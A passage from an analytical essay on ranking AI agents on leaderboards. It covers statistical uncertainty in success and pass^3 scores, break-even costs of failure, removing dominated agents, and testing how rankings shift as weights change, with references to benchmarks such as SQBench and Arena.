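C is best below about $157, D from there to $1,080, and A above that. B is now the agent that never wins, because its failures are spread over too many tasks.

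### How firm the results are

If the success rates come from one run of each of the 200 tasks, their standard errors are about 3 points (√(0.74 × 0.26 / 200) = 3.1 points for B, and 3.2 for D). B solved 148 tasks and D solved 144, so the 2-point gap between them could be due to chance. Even with a paired comparison and the three runs per task that pass^3 requires, the standard error of the gap would be at least 1.8 points.

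B's dominance over D depends on that gap. If D's true success rate is slightly higher than B's, D belongs on the three-axis frontier. The leaderboard should still show D and mark its position as uncertain.

D's lead over B on pass^3 is much more certain, at 16 points with a standard error of about 5. It is less clear whether D meets a minimum of 0.60, since the 95% interval for its score runs from about 0.57 to 0.71.

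The break-even values are uncertain too. Without pairing, the 95% interval for A's lead over B in success runs from −2 to 14 points, so A might be worth its price once a failure costs $76, or it might never be. The break-even between B and C is about $56 but could be anywhere from $34 to $162. Publishing these ranges would help a buyer more than quoting the break-even values to the cent.

### A procedure for choosing

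The results above suggest a procedure for a leaderboard designer or a buyer. The example below applies it to a team that wants one agent for recurring maintenance jobs that run unattended overnight.

1. **Name the user and the decision.** The team has to choose one agent, and a job that works one night and fails the next is a serious problem.
2. **Set floors and ceilings.** The team requires a pass^3 of at least 0.60 and will pay at most $5 per run, which leaves A and D. It should set these limits before seeing any results. Jarmak gives the same advice about the smallest difference that would change a decision, because otherwise the results can redefine what counts as a win.
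3. **Remove dominated agents.** The comparison has to include every axis that has a floor or ceiling. If the team had removed dominated agents on success, cost and time first, B would have eliminated D and then failed the pass^3 floor itself. The team would have been left with A at $4.00 and never considered D at $1.80.
4. **Price what has a price.** Waiting overnight costs this team nothing. If it pays L for each failed run, A's expected loss is 4.00 + 0.20L and D's is 1.80 + 0.28L. D is better when a failure costs less than $27.50, and A is better above that.
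5. **Vary the weights and report how often the winner changes.** Where there are prices instead of weights, the team varies those.

*Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) follows part of this procedure. For each combination of task and hardware, it finds the frontier on accuracy, energy and latency. It then scales the three measures, weights them equally and recommends the agent with the best balance. Scaling prevents the measure with the largest numbers from dominating, but together with the equal weights it also fixes how much accuracy to trade for a given saving in energy, a choice no user made.

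The simplest way to carry out the last step is to change one weight at a time. Suppose the three-axis score splits the weight not given to success equally between cost and time. C leads when success has less than 33.6% of the weight, B leads between 33.6% and 68.3%, and A leads above 68.3%. Equal weights give success 33.3%, so raising its weight by less than half a percentage point moves the lead from C to B.

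The designer can also vary all the weights at once. The OECD handbook describes drawing 10,000 random sets of weights to test how a composite score relates to another measure, and a designer can use the same method to count how often each agent ranks first. If every combination of weights on success, cost and time is equally likely, C wins 55% of the time, B 34% and A 10%. Adding E changes these shares to 47% for C, 35% for B and 18% for A.

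Those percentages are not the chances that each agent suits a given buyer. They treat a score that gives success 2% of the weight as just as reasonable as one that gives it 50%. Varying prices over a range that real users might have avoids this. The following table shows which agent has the lowest expected loss:

| Cost of a failure | Waiting free | $0.50 a minute | $1 a minute | $2 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
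| $20 | B | C | C | C |
| $50 | A | B | C | C |
| $100 | A | B | B | C |
| $200 | A | A | A | B |

C wins six of the 16 cases, and A and B win five each, so a designer should not publish a single overall winner. But a team that knows waiting costs it nothing can read just the column for that case, where A wins if a failure costs more than about $47.

Real benchmarks can be much more stable. *SQBench* (2026), which tests agents on 220 tasks, compares its main ranking with the rankings produced by four other weightings of its three task groups. For each, it reports the correlation with the main ranking, how many agents remain in the top ten, and which agent comes first. Changing the weights from 20%, 60% and 20% to equal thirds left Kimi K3 in first place and kept nine of the top ten, with a rank correlation of 0.976. These weights combine success rates on different groups of tasks, and agents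 that do well on one group probably tend to do well on the others. Higher success often comes with higher cost, so testing different weights is more important for a score that combines the two.

Testing how a ranking changes with different weights doesn't account for noise in the results. Arena, a leaderboard for language models, publishes each model's rank with the best and worst ranks that its confidence interval allows. A leaderboard with a composite score could vary both the weights and the measured results, recalculate the ranking each time, and publish each agent's range of ranks.
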